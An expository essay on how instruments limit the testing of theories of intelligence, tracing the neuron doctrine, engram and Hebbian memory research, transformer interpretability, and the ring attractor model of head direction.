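# How measurement tools limit the testing of theories of intelligence in neuroscience and AI

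## What a theory of mechanism needs from its instruments

Neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks both try to explain how a physical system produces intelligent behaviour. Such an explanation describes a *mechanism*: the parts of the system, what each part does, and how they interact to produce a behaviour, such as recalling a face or choosing the next word of a sentence. To test an explanation, researchers need an *instrument*, which here means any procedure that turns the state of a system into data. Microscopes are instruments in this sense, and so are statistical methods that extract patterns from recordings. Theories about brains and networks have often come decades before the instruments needed to test them, and in the meantime people have argued over inconclusive data. The old dispute over whether nerve cells are separate is a useful example because it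 was eventually resolved.

### Whether nerve cells are separate

By the 1850s biologists accepted that plants and animals consist of cells, but nervous tissue looked like an exception because it appeared as a soft tangle under the microscope. In the early 1870s the German anatomist Joseph von Gerlach proposed that nerve fibres merge into a continuous web, an idea that became the reticular theory. The rival neuron doctrine holds that each nerve cell, or *neuron*, is a separate unit that meets its neighbours without merging with them.

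Both sides came to rely on one stain. *The History of the Synapse* (Sotelo, 2020) reports that the Italian anatomist Camillo Golgi discovered it by accident in 1873, when a piece of brain he had hardened in potassium dichromate fell into a jar of silver nitrate. When he sliced the tissue some days later, single nerve cells stood out black on yellow, and he could follow the cell body, the branching *dendrites* and the one long fibre, the *axon*. The silver fills only a few cells and leaves the rest clear, for reasons that are still largely unknown. In Spain, Santiago Ramón y Cajal saw such slides in 1887 and made the method reliable by running the tissue through the chemicals two or three times and by using young animals, whose axons still lack most of the fatty sheath (myelin) that keeps the silver out.

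Golgi and Ramón y Cajal shared the Nobel Prize in 1906 and lectured on consecutive days. In *The neuron doctrine*, Golgi (1906) defended what he called the diffuse nerve network, a mesh of fine axon branches that he found throughout the grey matter. In *The structure and connexions of neurons*, Ramón y Cajal (1906) said that nerve cells touch but do not join. They disagreed even about particular cells. In the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, small neurons near the surface send their axons towards the large Purkinje cells. Ramón y Cajal saw those axons end in a tight basket of branches around the Purkinje cell body. Golgi reported that they only pass close by and then merge into the network of the layer below.

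The stain could not settle this because diffraction limits what a light microscope can resolve. The microscope blurs together any two points closer than about d = λ / (2 NA), where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, expresses how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With green light of 550 nanometres and an excellent lens with an NA of 1.4, d is about 196 nanometres. At a chemical *synapse*, where one neuron signals to another by releasing a substance, the gap between the cells is 20 to 40 nanometres wide, about a tenth to a fifth of d. The membranes on either side are roughly 10 nanometres thick. Two fibres that touch can therefore look the same as two that have fused.

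Golgi and Ramón y Cajal both partly recognized that their methods limited what they could conclude. Golgi remarked that his colleagues considered embryonic nerve cells "independent only because we cannot prove that more intimate connections do exist". Ramón y Cajal conceded that a future stain might reveal filaments joining the cells into a whole, and wrote, "Our assertion can go no further than the revelations of contemporary methods."

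He had better grounds for his answer than the images alone, though. Several stains with different chemistry had shown him the same free endings. Other researchers had found that when they cut a nerve, the wasting stayed within particular groups of cells, which is hard to explain if all the cells form one web. The physiologist Charles Sherrington, who named the synapse in 1897, also found reflexes easier to explain with separate cells, because a signal is slightly delayed as it crosses the spinal cord and one input can suppress another. Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, concludes that the stain cannot have produced the neuron doctrine, since it served both camps equally well. He credits the advance to Ramón y Cajal's decision to look at simple and immature tissue. Sotelo takes nearly the opposite view, that most if not all scientific advances arise from a new technique.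 Parker seems to have the stronger case for the 1880s and Sotelo for the 1950s, because the indirect evidence, though good, had left room for dissent. Philipp Stöhr in Bonn went on denying that synapses exist in the nerves of the internal organs, and Sotelo heard lecturers in Paris repeat the idea in 1962.

Electron microscopes form images with electrons, whose wavelength is far shorter than that of light. In 1954 and 1955, Sanford Palay and George Palade, and separately Eduardo De Robertis and Stanley Bennett, published electron micrographs of synapses that showed a membrane around each cell and a space between them. But many membranes in De Robertis and Bennett's images were broken, and someone who believed that neurons formed a continuous network could have taken the holes for passages between cells. Sotelo explains that Palay avoided most of this damage by choosing a cluster of neurons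 at the surface of the brainstem, where he could drip the preservative onto living tissue. Better preservatives, which Palay's group pumped through the blood vessels in a 1962 procedure, removed many of the remaining artefacts.

In the late 1950s physiologists working on crayfish found neurons that pass current directly to one another, and others later found the same thing in vertebrates, including mammals. At these *electrical synapses* the membranes are only 2 to 4 nanometres apart, and protein channels less than 2 nanometres wide bridge the gap, so ions flow from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. *Bright lights, big synapses* (Ackley, 2024) counts both Ramón y Cajal and Golgi as correct, which is generous to Golgi, because electrical synapses are a minority, each cell keeps its own membrane, and they do not form the mesh that he drew. But electron microscopy does not refute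 one part of his position. Golgi had said that nobody needed to assume fused fibres, since impulses might pass between fibres lying so close together. He chiefly rejected the idea that each nerve cell acts individually, and even a sharp image of the gap between cells has little bearing on whether neurons work singly or in groups.

### Terms for judging a measurement

The same episode illustrates most of the terms needed for later cases. *Resolution* is the smallest difference in space or time that an instrument can register, and the light microscope's resolution was too low. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant parts that an instrument records at once. Golgi's stain had very low coverage, which was a great advantage because a slide with every cell blackened would have been unreadable.

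Low coverage can also mislead. Some opponents of the neuron doctrine held that a nerve fibre forms from a chain of many cells. As evidence, they cited cut nerves whose far end had regrown even though the scar between the stumps seemed to contain no fibres. Ramón y Cajal replied that their stains did not mark fibres without myelin. Using a silver method that did, he and Gheorghe Marinesco found many fibres in the scar, loosely tangled and reaching the far end by long detours.

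A *proxy* is a quantity that researchers measure in place of the one their theory is about. The edge of a silver deposit was a fair proxy for the edge of a cell except at the contacts between cells, which were the subject of the dispute. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to part of a system, made to see what depends on it. In 1930, Fernando de Castro, a pupil of Ramón y Cajal, reported cutting the nerve leading into a cluster of neurons outside the brain. Within 12 to 36 hours, most of the incoming endings had decayed while the cells they touched looked unchanged, which would be odd if the endings and cells were one continuous body.

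*Ground truth* is independent knowledge of how a system works that researchers can use to check a method's answer. Electron microscopy eventually provided it for the narrow question of where one cell ends, and anatomists could then check whether the older drawings were right. Researchers have ground truth of this kind for almost no questions about how a brain remembers or reasons.

### What is computed, how, and in what

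The neuron dispute was about what the brain consists of, but most theories of intelligence concern something less tangible. Researchers usually classify these theories using three levels of explanation for systems that process information, which the neuroscientist David Marr set out in *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it follows and how it represents its inputs and results. The implementation level covers the hardware that carries out the procedure. Marr's example was a cash register, which computes sums. It might add decimal digits from the right, carrying as it goes, or add binary digits, and it might use gears or transistors.

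Behaviour is good evidence about which computation a system performs. If someone presses an adding machine's keys and reads the totals for a while, addition becomes the only sensible hypothesis. Behaviour is much weaker evidence about the procedure, because different procedures can compute the same thing. Speed sometimes helps to identify the procedure, but a famous experiment shows the limit of this approach. In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg gave people a short list of digits to remember, showed them one more digit, and timed how long they took to decide whether it was on the list. Each extra item on the list added about 38 milliseconds, which looks like a search through the list one item at a time.

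James Townsend and others later showed that searching all the items at once can produce the same times. Suppose comparisons happen one after another, and each takes a random, exponentially distributed time with an average of 1/v. A list of n items then takes n/v on average. Now suppose all n comparisons start together and share a fixed capacity v. The first finishes after 1/v on average. Its share of the capacity passes to the others, so the next finishes after a further 1/v on average, and so on until the last finishes at n/v. The full distribution of response times also matches, so under these assumptions no amount of timing data from this task can distinguish the two procedures.

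Behavioural data can rule out some possible mechanisms. Sternberg's data, for example, rule out any procedure that takes as long for two digits as for six. Choosing among the remaining procedures requires looking inside the system, and even then more than one explanation may fit, as researchers have found with circuits in artificial networks.

### Neurons and the tools that record them

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Signals arriving at the neuron's dendrites push that voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold, the cell fires a *spike*, a swing of roughly 100 millivolts that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the axon. A spike is all-or-nothing, so most accounts of what neurons signal deal with how often they fire and when. At the end of the axon, the spike releases small packets of a chemical transmitter into the synaptic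 gap. The transmitter binds to receptors on the next neuron and changes that neuron's voltage. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, many with thousands of synapses.

A theory of how a brain computes is usually about spikes and synaptic strengths. The table gives typical figures for the main recording tools, but particular setups can do better or worse.

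| Tool | What it physically registers | Spatial scale | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltage on the skin, from the summed currents of very many neurons | Centimetres | Milliseconds |
| MEG (magnetoencephalography) | Magnetic fields outside the head, from much the same currents | Millimetres to centimetres | Milliseconds |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in blood oxygen | 1 to 3 millimetres | Seconds |
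| Electrodes in the tissue | Voltage beside or inside a neuron | Single neurons | Under a millisecond |
| Calcium imaging | Light from a molecule that glows when calcium enters an active cell | Single neurons | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds |
| Electron microscopy | Electrons scattered by metal-stained tissue | Nanometres | None: the tissue is dead |

Every method in the table has a drawback. Electron microscopy can show each synapse in a block of tissue, but it doesn't record activity, and the strength of a synapse can at best be guessed from its size. EEG is fast enough to follow brain activity, but it adds together the signals of whole regions. Calcium imaging and fMRI are both indirect: calcium imaging measures a glow that lags behind the spikes, and fMRI measures blood oxygen. Electrodes record spikes directly, but only from a small fraction of neurons. An array that records a thousand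 neurons in a mouse, which is a good result, samples about one in 70,000 of the neurons in that brain.

Intervening is harder than recording. Surgeons and physiologists have long cut tissue or stimulated it with current, which also affects whatever lies nearby. Optogenetics is more selective. Experimenters give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and then switch those cells with light. Parker doubts that it has changed the theories much. One of his examples is a study reported in the news as the discovery of the brain's thirst circuit. Physiologists had linked the region it examined to drinking since at least 1970, and the new finding was that the region contains two populations of neurons with opposite effects. Parker does not belittle the result, which made an existing explanation more precise, as better instruments usually do.

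### Transformers, and the difference in access

The artificial systems in the later cases are mostly *transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It computes these probabilities using numbers called *weights*, which training adjusts gradually until the predictions are good and which then stay fixed. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose internals researchers still study because it is small, has about 124 million weights.

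GPT-2 small turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, then passes the vectors through twelve *layers*. Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of twelve *attention heads*. A head compares the vector at one position with those at that position and earlier ones, assigns them shares of attention that add up to one, and brings back a mixture of their information in those proportions. This is how information from a name near the start of a sentence can reach a pronoun later on. The second part, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately.

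Neither part overwrites the vector. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this:

x → x + (sum of the heads' outputs), and then x → x + MLP(x)

Researchers call this running total the *residual stream* because every component reads from it and adds its result back into it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. An *activation* is the value of a single unit for a particular input. Weights stay the same from one text to the next while activations change with every token, so weights are loosely comparable to synaptic strengths and activations to neural firing.

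Researchers who have an artificial network's weights can record and change its activity far more completely than physiologists can an animal's. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the residual stream of GPT-2 small after each of its twelve layers contains 12 × 1,000 × 768 values in total, a little over nine million. A laptop can store all of them at the precision with which they were computed, with no electrode noise or missing cells. Interventions are also easy. A researcher can set one attention head's output to zero and run the same text again, knowing that nothing else in the starting conditions has changed, which no physiologist can say of an animal on its second trial. The companies that build the most capable models mostly keep the weights private, so access limits outside researchers studying those models, but not the companies' own researchers or anyone working on an open model.

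Interpretation is what limits research into how a language model works. Nobody wrote the weights by hand, so no design document explains them, and researchers cannot tell from a complete printout of nine million activations whether the model has identified who a pronoun refers to. To find out, they add further instruments, such as a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from the activations. These instruments raise the old questions about proxies again, even though the raw data are perfect. Golgi and Ramón y Cajal argued over what the same stained cells showed, and a microscope with finer resolution eventually answered the structural part of their question. Finer resolution cannot settle a disagreement about what a language model computes, because the recordings are already complete and exact. Researchers will have to look for the answer by intervening on the model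 and by testing their methods on systems whose workings they know.

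## Where memories are stored: the search for the memory trace

If an animal behaves differently today because of something that happened last week, the event must have left a physical change in it. In 1904 the German zoologist Richard Semon named that change the *engram*. *The Emergent Engram* quotes his definition, an "enduring though primarily latent modification in the irritable substance produced by a stimulus", and explains that he left it vague on purpose because physiologists knew too little to be more exact. An engram might be a change inside one cell, in the connections among thousands of cells, or in something else. For the next half century, researchers looked for it mainly by destroying part of an animal's brain and seeing what the animal could no longer do.

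### Lashley's rats

The American psychologist Karl Lashley searched for the engram this way for about thirty years, mostly in hungry rats that ran a maze for food. Lashley and Ball (1929) described the routine in an experiment on the spinal cord. Each rat had five trials a day in a maze with eight blind alleys until it made ten runs in a row without an error. After a week's rest it relearned the maze to the same standard, which showed how much a healthy rat forgets in a week. The rat then had the operation, rested for another week and relearned the maze again.

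Lashley destroyed patches of cortex, the brain's outer sheet, on both sides of a trained rat's brain and counted the errors the rat made while it relearned the task. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology* describes one such experiment, on 19 rats that lost between 14 and 50 per cent of their cortex. In other experiments he operated before training the rats. He later sliced each brain to work out how much cortex was missing.

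Lashley published the main results in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929). He and Wiley later tabulated the correlations between damage size and the number of errors in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*. For rats that learned after surgery, the correlation was 0.86 in a maze with eight blind alleys, 0.65 with three and 0.30 with one. The location of the damage seemed not to matter. Lashley called the effect of size *mass action* and areas that could stand in for one another *equipotential*. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), he concluded that memory belongs to "the total mass of tissue" and not to individual cells. He compared the cortex to an electric sign, on which the same letters can move across different lamps.

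The figures for memory are weaker than that conclusion suggests. The correlation of 0.86 comes from rats that first saw the maze after surgery, so it measures learning rather than memory. For rats that already knew the eight-alley maze, it was 0.51, so the size of the damage accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in errors (0.51² ≈ 0.26). In the simplest maze it was zero. Lashley also found that not every memory is spread over the whole cortex. Rats lost a learned choice between light and dark only when he damaged the visual area, and the more of it he removed, the more retraining they needed. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), his 1950 review concluded that memories are distributed *within* functional areas rather than held in isolated connections running from input to output.

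Other accounts fit his lesion results just as well. Suppose a maze habit depends on 10,000 specialised cells scattered evenly over the cortex. Destroying any fifth of the cortex removes about 2,000 of them, so the loss depends on the lesion's size and not its location, even though every cell has its own job. Lashley raised this possibility himself but still argued for total mass. His lesions couldn't distinguish between the two ideas, because even one per cent of a rat's cortex contains roughly 300,000 neurons.

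Maze results were also hard to interpret because a rat can find its way by several senses. Pickett (1952) cites experiments in which rats kept a maze habit after losing either of two senses, one of them smell, but did worse after losing both. A larger lesion would leave a rat fewer senses to use, wherever the lesion was made. Lashley had a good reply to the simplest version of this objection. Blinding a trained rat did not harm its maze habit, but destroying its visual cortex did, even if the rat had been blind throughout training. The visual cortex must therefore contribute something besides sight, but this doesn't show that it contributes the same thing as every other area.

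Lashley and Wiley also acknowledged that large cortical lesions unavoidably damage the structures underneath. In a rat these include the hippocampus, which later experimenters found important for learning places. Some memories may not depend on the cortex at all. In the 1980s Richard Thompson's group showed that a small lesion deep in a rabbit's cerebellum abolishes a learned eyeblink. This memory trace is much more local than Lashley's results would suggest.

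### Hebb's rule

Donald Hebb, a former student of Lashley's, proposed a mechanism that could explain both distributed damage and specialised connections. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), he suggested that a memory is a *cell assembly*, a group of neurons, possibly far apart, that excite one another strongly enough for activity in some of them to spread to the rest. Experience would build an assembly by strengthening the synapse between two cells when one repeatedly helped to fire the other. As *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* recounts, others had already placed memory at the synapse, but Hebb combined the idea with a theory of how groups of cells could represent things.

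In its simplest form the rule is

Δw = η x y

where w is the strength of a synapse, Δw is the change in it, x is the activity of the sending cell, y is the activity of the receiving cell, and η sets the speed of learning. Take three cells, A, B and C, with no effective connections between them, and let η be 0.1. An experience makes all three fire together five times, with x and y equal to 1 each time, so every connection among them reaches 0.5. A fourth cell, D, stays silent and gains nothing. If a cell fires whenever its input reaches 0.8, a later cue that activates only A and B will deliver 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 to C, which fires, and nothing to D. The group completes itself from a part, much as a smell can bring back a whole scene. The rule as written can only strengthen synapses, so later theorists added ways for them to weaken.

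To test this, an experimenter would have to measure the strength of a particular synapse, control the firing of the cells on both sides, measure the synapse again, and then show that a memory depended on the change. Nobody could do even the first step in 1949. Physiologists began recording from inside neurons of the mammalian spinal cord only in the early 1950s. Lashley had correctly complained in 1930 that there was no evidence that synapses vary in strength.

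That evidence came in 1973, when Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo stimulated a bundle of fibres that enters the hippocampus in anaesthetised rabbits and recorded the combined response of the cells it reaches. In 15 of 18 rabbits, short bursts of rapid stimulation increased the response to a single test pulse for 30 minutes to 10 hours. Neuroscientists call this lasting increase *long-term potentiation*, or LTP, and a lasting decrease *long-term depression*, or LTD. Physiologists later found that the most common form of LTP depends on joint activity because of a molecule called the NMDA receptor, which lets calcium into the receiving cell only when transmitter has arrived and the cell is already strongly excited.

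LTP was still only a proxy for learning. Bliss and Lømo had shown that strong stimulation can change synapses for hours, but their animals were unconscious and learning nothing. *Kinase and Phosphatase Engagement Is Dissociated Between Memory Formation and Extinction* notes that researchers reported correlations between LTP and memory for decades before anyone demonstrated a causal link.

### Switching memories on and off

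Experimenters can show that cells are *sufficient* for recall by activating them to produce the remembered behaviour, or *necessary* for it by silencing them to prevent that behaviour. Both tests require finding the right cells first, which Lashley had no way to do. Geneticists later learned to mark recently active neurons using *c-fos*, a gene that neurons briefly switch on after being very active.

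For a 2012 experiment, Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory bred mice in which *c-fos* activity could switch on a second gene, for a light-sensitive protein that makes a neuron fire. Doxycycline, a drug in the animals' food, kept the second gene off. The team removed the drug and gave the mice foot shocks in a box, so that cells active during the experience became sensitive to light. They studied cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where few cells respond to any one experience. They then moved the mice to a different, safe box and flashed light into the dentate gyrus 20 times a second, and the mice froze, as frightened mice do. Mice with a similar number of light-sensitive cells but no shocks did not freeze. Neither did shocked mice whose light-sensitive cells had been active in a harmless box instead, so the freezing was not a response to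 stimulating just any group of cells there.

In the 2013 experiment, the team tagged the cells active in a harmless box, then activated them with light while shocking the mice in a second box. The mice later froze in the first box, where they had never been shocked. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, call this a false memory. The same procedure failed with cells in CA1, the hippocampal area two steps further along the circuit. Later work summarised in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* found that CA1 cells respond better to 4 flashes a second than to 20, so the failure may have been due more to the stimulation than to the cells.

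Both experiments test sufficiency. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* cites a test of necessity by Denny and colleagues, who used light to silence tagged dentate gyrus cells during recall and found that the mice showed less fear. *Revolutions in Neuroscience* treats the Tonegawa experiments as a leading example of what optogenetics made possible. Those experiments also count against Parker's doubts about how much the technique has changed neuroscience, since no earlier method could test the role of the particular cells that took part in one experience.

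Hebb's proposal, however, was about synapses rather than whole cells. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues manipulated synapses directly in rats. Sound information reaches the amygdala, a region needed for learned fear, along fibres that the team made sensitive to light. They then paired flashes on those fibres with shocks, so the flashes served as a warning tone. Trained rats stopped pressing a lever for a reward when the flashes came. Next the team delivered one flash a second for fifteen minutes, which causes LTD, and the rats no longer reacted to the warning flashes. Bursts at 100 flashes a second, which cause LTP, brought the reaction back.

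*Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* reports a similar result with a real tone. Weakening a chosen set of inputs a day after training reduced mice's fear of the tone for up to 14 days but did not change their fear of the training box. Strengthening those inputs restored the fear of the tone.

This is good evidence that a learned response to a cue depends on the strength of the synapses that carry the cue's signal. It is less clear what the result shows about stored content. A burst of identical flashes carries no information about what the rat learned, so it could not have rebuilt a detailed record that LTD had erased. Either the record survived elsewhere and the rat lost only its access to it, or the strength of this one pathway is the whole memory in this very simple task. *Neural ensembles* takes the first view and describes the treatment as disconnecting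 and reconnecting the cue's pathway to an engram in the amygdala.

### Learning without joint firing

Synaptic change can matter for memory even if Hebb was wrong about what causes it. The clearest challenge to his account comes from *place cells*, hippocampal neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's *place field*. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues recorded from inside CA1 neurons while mice ran on a treadmill, and injected current to force a *plateau potential*, a large and unusually long rise in voltage. A single plateau could give a silent cell a place field near where the mouse was when the plateau occurred. *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model* explains the inference that inputs from CA3, the area just before CA1 in the hippocampal circuit, had strengthened if they were active within several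 seconds of the plateau.

Bittner's team named this *behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity*. Earlier experiments on Hebbian learning had found that the two cells must fire within tens of milliseconds of each other. Here the sending cell could be active seconds too early to have helped fire the receiving cell, or even active afterwards. Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, model the effect with an *eligibility trace*, a temporary chemical mark that an input leaves at its synapse. Leaving out much of their model, the change for an input that came t seconds before the plateau is

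Δw = η P exp(−t/τ)

where P is the size of the plateau and τ is how long the mark takes to fade. If τ is one second, an input two seconds before the plateau keeps about 14 per cent of its effect. If τ is 20 milliseconds, a typical Hebbian value, nothing measurable is left.

*Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* reports that a plateau strengthens weak synapses and weakens strong ones, so the change depends on the synapse's existing strength and not on how well the two cells' firing matches. The process also seems to happen without an experimenter's electrode. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* describes silent cells that acquired place fields in a single lap as mice learned a track.

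How much of Hebb's theory survives depends on how strictly one reads it. *A realistic computational model for the formation of a Place Cell* points out that the new rule still depends on the interval between activity in the sending and receiving cells, though over a much wider window. That does not seem enough to make the rule Hebbian, because Hebb required one cell to take part in firing the other, and these inputs did not. His broader claim, that the brain stores experience by changing synapses according to activity, still stands. Linking a place field to anything the mouse remembers would also require further evidence.

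### Engram cells under the electron microscope

A second challenge comes from anatomy. If neurons that are active together strengthen their connections, engram cells should be connected more strongly to one another than to neighbouring cells. Light microscopy had supported this prediction. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* reviews an experiment that labelled synapses in different colours according to which cells had been active. After fear learning, synapses between CA3 and CA1 engram cells were larger and denser.

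Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined the same connection with electron microscopes in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*. Their *c-fos* tag produced an enzyme that stains cells for electron microscopy. A drug injected 30 minutes after the shocks made the tag permanent. The tag marked about 9 per cent of cells in CA1 and CA3, compared with about 2.5 per cent in untrained mice. A week later the team imaged blocks of CA1, each with roughly 200,000 synapses, in three mice that had received shocks and two that had only explored the box, and used software to trace the cells.

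Tagged cells did not connect preferentially to one another. Among the synapses whose size the team measured, 15.1 per cent of those from tagged CA3 axons were on tagged CA1 cells, compared with 14.7 per cent of those from untagged axons. Tagged and untagged axons did differ in the shape of their connections. Some axon terminals contact several *spines*, the small knobs on dendrites that receive synapses, and these multiple contacts were about 1.6 times as common on tagged axons. Mice that had explored the box without shocks did not show this difference.

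The sizes of the synapses are even harder to reconcile with Hebb's rule. The table gives median volumes in cubic micrometres from Uytiepo and colleagues.

| CA3 axon | CA1 dendrite | Head of the spine | Axon terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged | Untagged | 0.024 | 0.11 |
| Untagged | Tagged | 0.024 | 0.13 |
| Tagged | Untagged | 0.032 | 0.19 |
| Tagged | Tagged | 0.031 | 0.21 |

Hebb's rule predicts that synapses in the last row will be the largest. Instead, synapses were larger wherever the sending cell had been active, and activity in the receiving cell made almost no difference to their size.

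This result falls short of a refutation for three reasons. The images come from a single moment a week after learning, and the team suggest that an early Hebbian phase might already have given way to something else. Synapse volume is only a proxy for synaptic strength. The more basic problem, which also affects the earlier colour-labelling result, is timing. The microscope resolves nanometres, but the *c-fos* tag used to choose which cells to compare is too slow to show whether they fired together. It marks cells that were strongly active at some point during a period of minutes or longer. Two tagged cells may never have fired within the same tenth of a second, and an untagged cell may have fired at the right moment but too weakly to switch on the gene.

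The multiple contacts may not be a general signature of memory either. Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*, report fewer such complex contacts after the same type of fear training, apparently the opposite result. Their group had earlier found that this type of memory goes with strengthened synapses in young mice, but with spines gaining extra inputs instead in old mice. If these findings hold, there may be no single synaptic change to find, even for one kind of memory in one part of the brain.

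### Storage or access

The light experiments left open whether the tagged cells contain the memory or only trigger it. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* describes how they could trigger it. The tagged cells in the dentate gyrus might represent only the box, and activating them might excite cells in the amygdala that hold the link between the box and the shock. The false-memory experiment fits this reading easily, since its cells were tagged in a box where no shocks were given.

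In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues in Tonegawa's laboratory trained mice to fear a box and, just afterwards, gave them a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The drug prevented the usual strengthening of synapses on engram cells, and a day later the mice barely reacted to the box. But shining light on the tagged cells still made the mice freeze. Ryan's team also found that tagged cells in the dentate gyrus had kept their preferential connections with tagged cells in CA3. They proposed that the pattern of connections stores a memory, and that stronger synapses let ordinary cues retrieve it.

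Other studies have also found that light can bring back memories that animals can't recall on their own. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes mice that learned a fear at 17 days old and forgot it, as infant mice do. At 63 days old, these mice froze when light activated the cells tagged in infancy, but mice that had received no shocks as infants did not. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, shining light on the path from CA3 to CA1 restored the memory of an object's old position a day after weak training, when mice can no longer recall it naturally.

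These results show that an animal can fail a memory test while a usable trace survives. Lashley knew this in a way, since he had noticed that rats with no sign of a habit could still relearn it faster than untrained rats. The results are weaker evidence that storage doesn't require strong synapses. Flashing light makes all the tagged cells fire together, far more forcefully than a familiar box would, and may push signals through the weak synapses that remain.

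The best evidence that these cells do more than trigger a memory comes from experiments that change what the animal remembers. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes work by Ko and colleagues on the new neurons that the dentate gyrus keeps producing in adult mice. These neurons gradually rearrange the engram's connections, and as they do, a mouse's fear spreads from the original box to similar ones. When the researchers prevented new neurons from forming, the memory stayed precise, and when they encouraged new neurons, it lost precision sooner. If the engram cells only triggered a memory stored elsewhere, rearranging their connections would not obviously have this effect, although it might if similar boxes could also activate the cells.

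The cells may also change in ways that don't involve synapses. Learning alters how readily a neuron fires, and *Neural ensembles* proposes this change as a second candidate for part of the engram. Uytiepo and colleagues found that tagged CA1 cells had become harder to excite a week after training. Parts of the engram may also lie outside the hippocampus. The brain-wide mapping study examined 247 regions of the mouse brain and identified 117 as likely to hold part of the engram for a single fear memory, and activating several groups of tagged cells at once produced stronger recall than activating one. Lashley was right that a memory can be spread widely, but wrong to conclude that individual cells don't matter. To settle whether those cells store the memory, researchers would need to work out from the cells' connections alone which box a mouse had learned to fear. The engram experiments so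 far have relied on knowing that in advance.

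## How the brain keeps a sense of direction: the ring attractor in the fly

An animal standing still in the dark gets no new evidence of which way it is facing, so its brain has to store the direction. Because this memory is a single angle, it is easier to study than the fear memories in the engram experiments. An experimenter who finds the right cells can read the angle and try to replace it with another. Theorists proposed a mechanism for rats in the 1990s, and experimenters confirmed most of it in fruit flies about twenty years later.

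### Head direction cells

In 1984 James Ranck reported cells near the rat's hippocampus that fire rapidly only when the animal's head points in one particular direction. Physiologists later found more of these *head direction cells* in the thalamus and the cortex. *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction* (Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, 1995) reviewed what was known about them. A cell that prefers north fires for north wherever the rat stands, so it isn't just responding to the sight of a landmark, whose bearing changes as the rat walks past. The tuning is broad, about 90 degrees across. It lasts for a while after the lights go out, although the preferred directions slowly drift. Some of the tuning also remains when someone turns the rat in the dark, so the balance organs of the inner ear probably contribute.

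### A ring that holds one bump

The model by Skaggs and colleagues can be drawn with the head direction cells around a circle, in order of preferred direction. The circle is only a way of drawing the network, and Skaggs and colleagues noted that the real cells are not laid out this way. Cells close together on the circle excite each other, and cells far apart inhibit each other. The only stable pattern is then a single cluster of active cells, the *bump*, and its position on the circle is the stored direction. *Representation of spatial orientation by the intrinsic dynamics* (Zhang, 1996) analysed how such a network behaves over time.

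A minimal version has cosine-shaped connections. Let θ be the direction a neuron prefers, h(θ) its total input, and r(θ) its firing rate, which equals h(θ) when that is positive and is zero otherwise. Then

τ dh(θ)/dt = −h(θ) + I + mean over θ′ of [J₀ + J₁ cos(θ − θ′)] r(θ′)

where θ′ runs over all the neurons in the ring and τ sets how fast a neuron responds. I is a steady drive, the same for every neuron, so it carries no information about direction. J₀ is negative and inhibits all the neurons equally. J₁ is positive, so it adds excitation between neurons with similar preferences and inhibition between those with opposite ones.

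Start with every neuron firing equally and add a slight ripple, a cos θ. The connections return it as (J₁/2) a cos θ, because cos² averages one half around a circle. If J₁ is below 2, the ripple comes back smaller and dies away. If J₁ is above 2, it grows until inhibition silences part of the ring. The active neurons then form a bump,

h(θ) = A [cos(θ − ψ) − cos c]

centred on ψ, with every neuron further than c from the centre silent. To last, the bump has to recreate itself when it passes through the connections. Working out the mean gives the condition

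J₁ = 2π / (c − sin c cos c)

with c in radians. A bump that fills the whole ring (c = π) needs J₁ = 2, which agrees with the ripple calculation. A bump 90 degrees wide at half its height, like the rat's tuning curves, has c ≈ 1.14 and needs J₁ ≈ 8.2. Inhibition must also be strong enough to stop the activity growing without limit, which here means J₀ below about −3.

Neither condition contains ψ, so the bump can rest at any angle and stay there. A network with a continuous range of resting states is a *continuous attractor*, and if those states form a circle, it is a *ring attractor*.

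To move the bump, add a small lopsided term, J₁ ε sin(θ − θ′), to the connections. The input that the bump sends back to itself now peaks slightly to one side of it, and the bump travels that way at a speed of

dψ/dt = ε/τ

The bump keeps pace with the head if ε is proportional to the animal's turning speed. When τ is 50 milliseconds, an ε of only about 0.08 is enough for the bump to follow a turn of 90 degrees per second.

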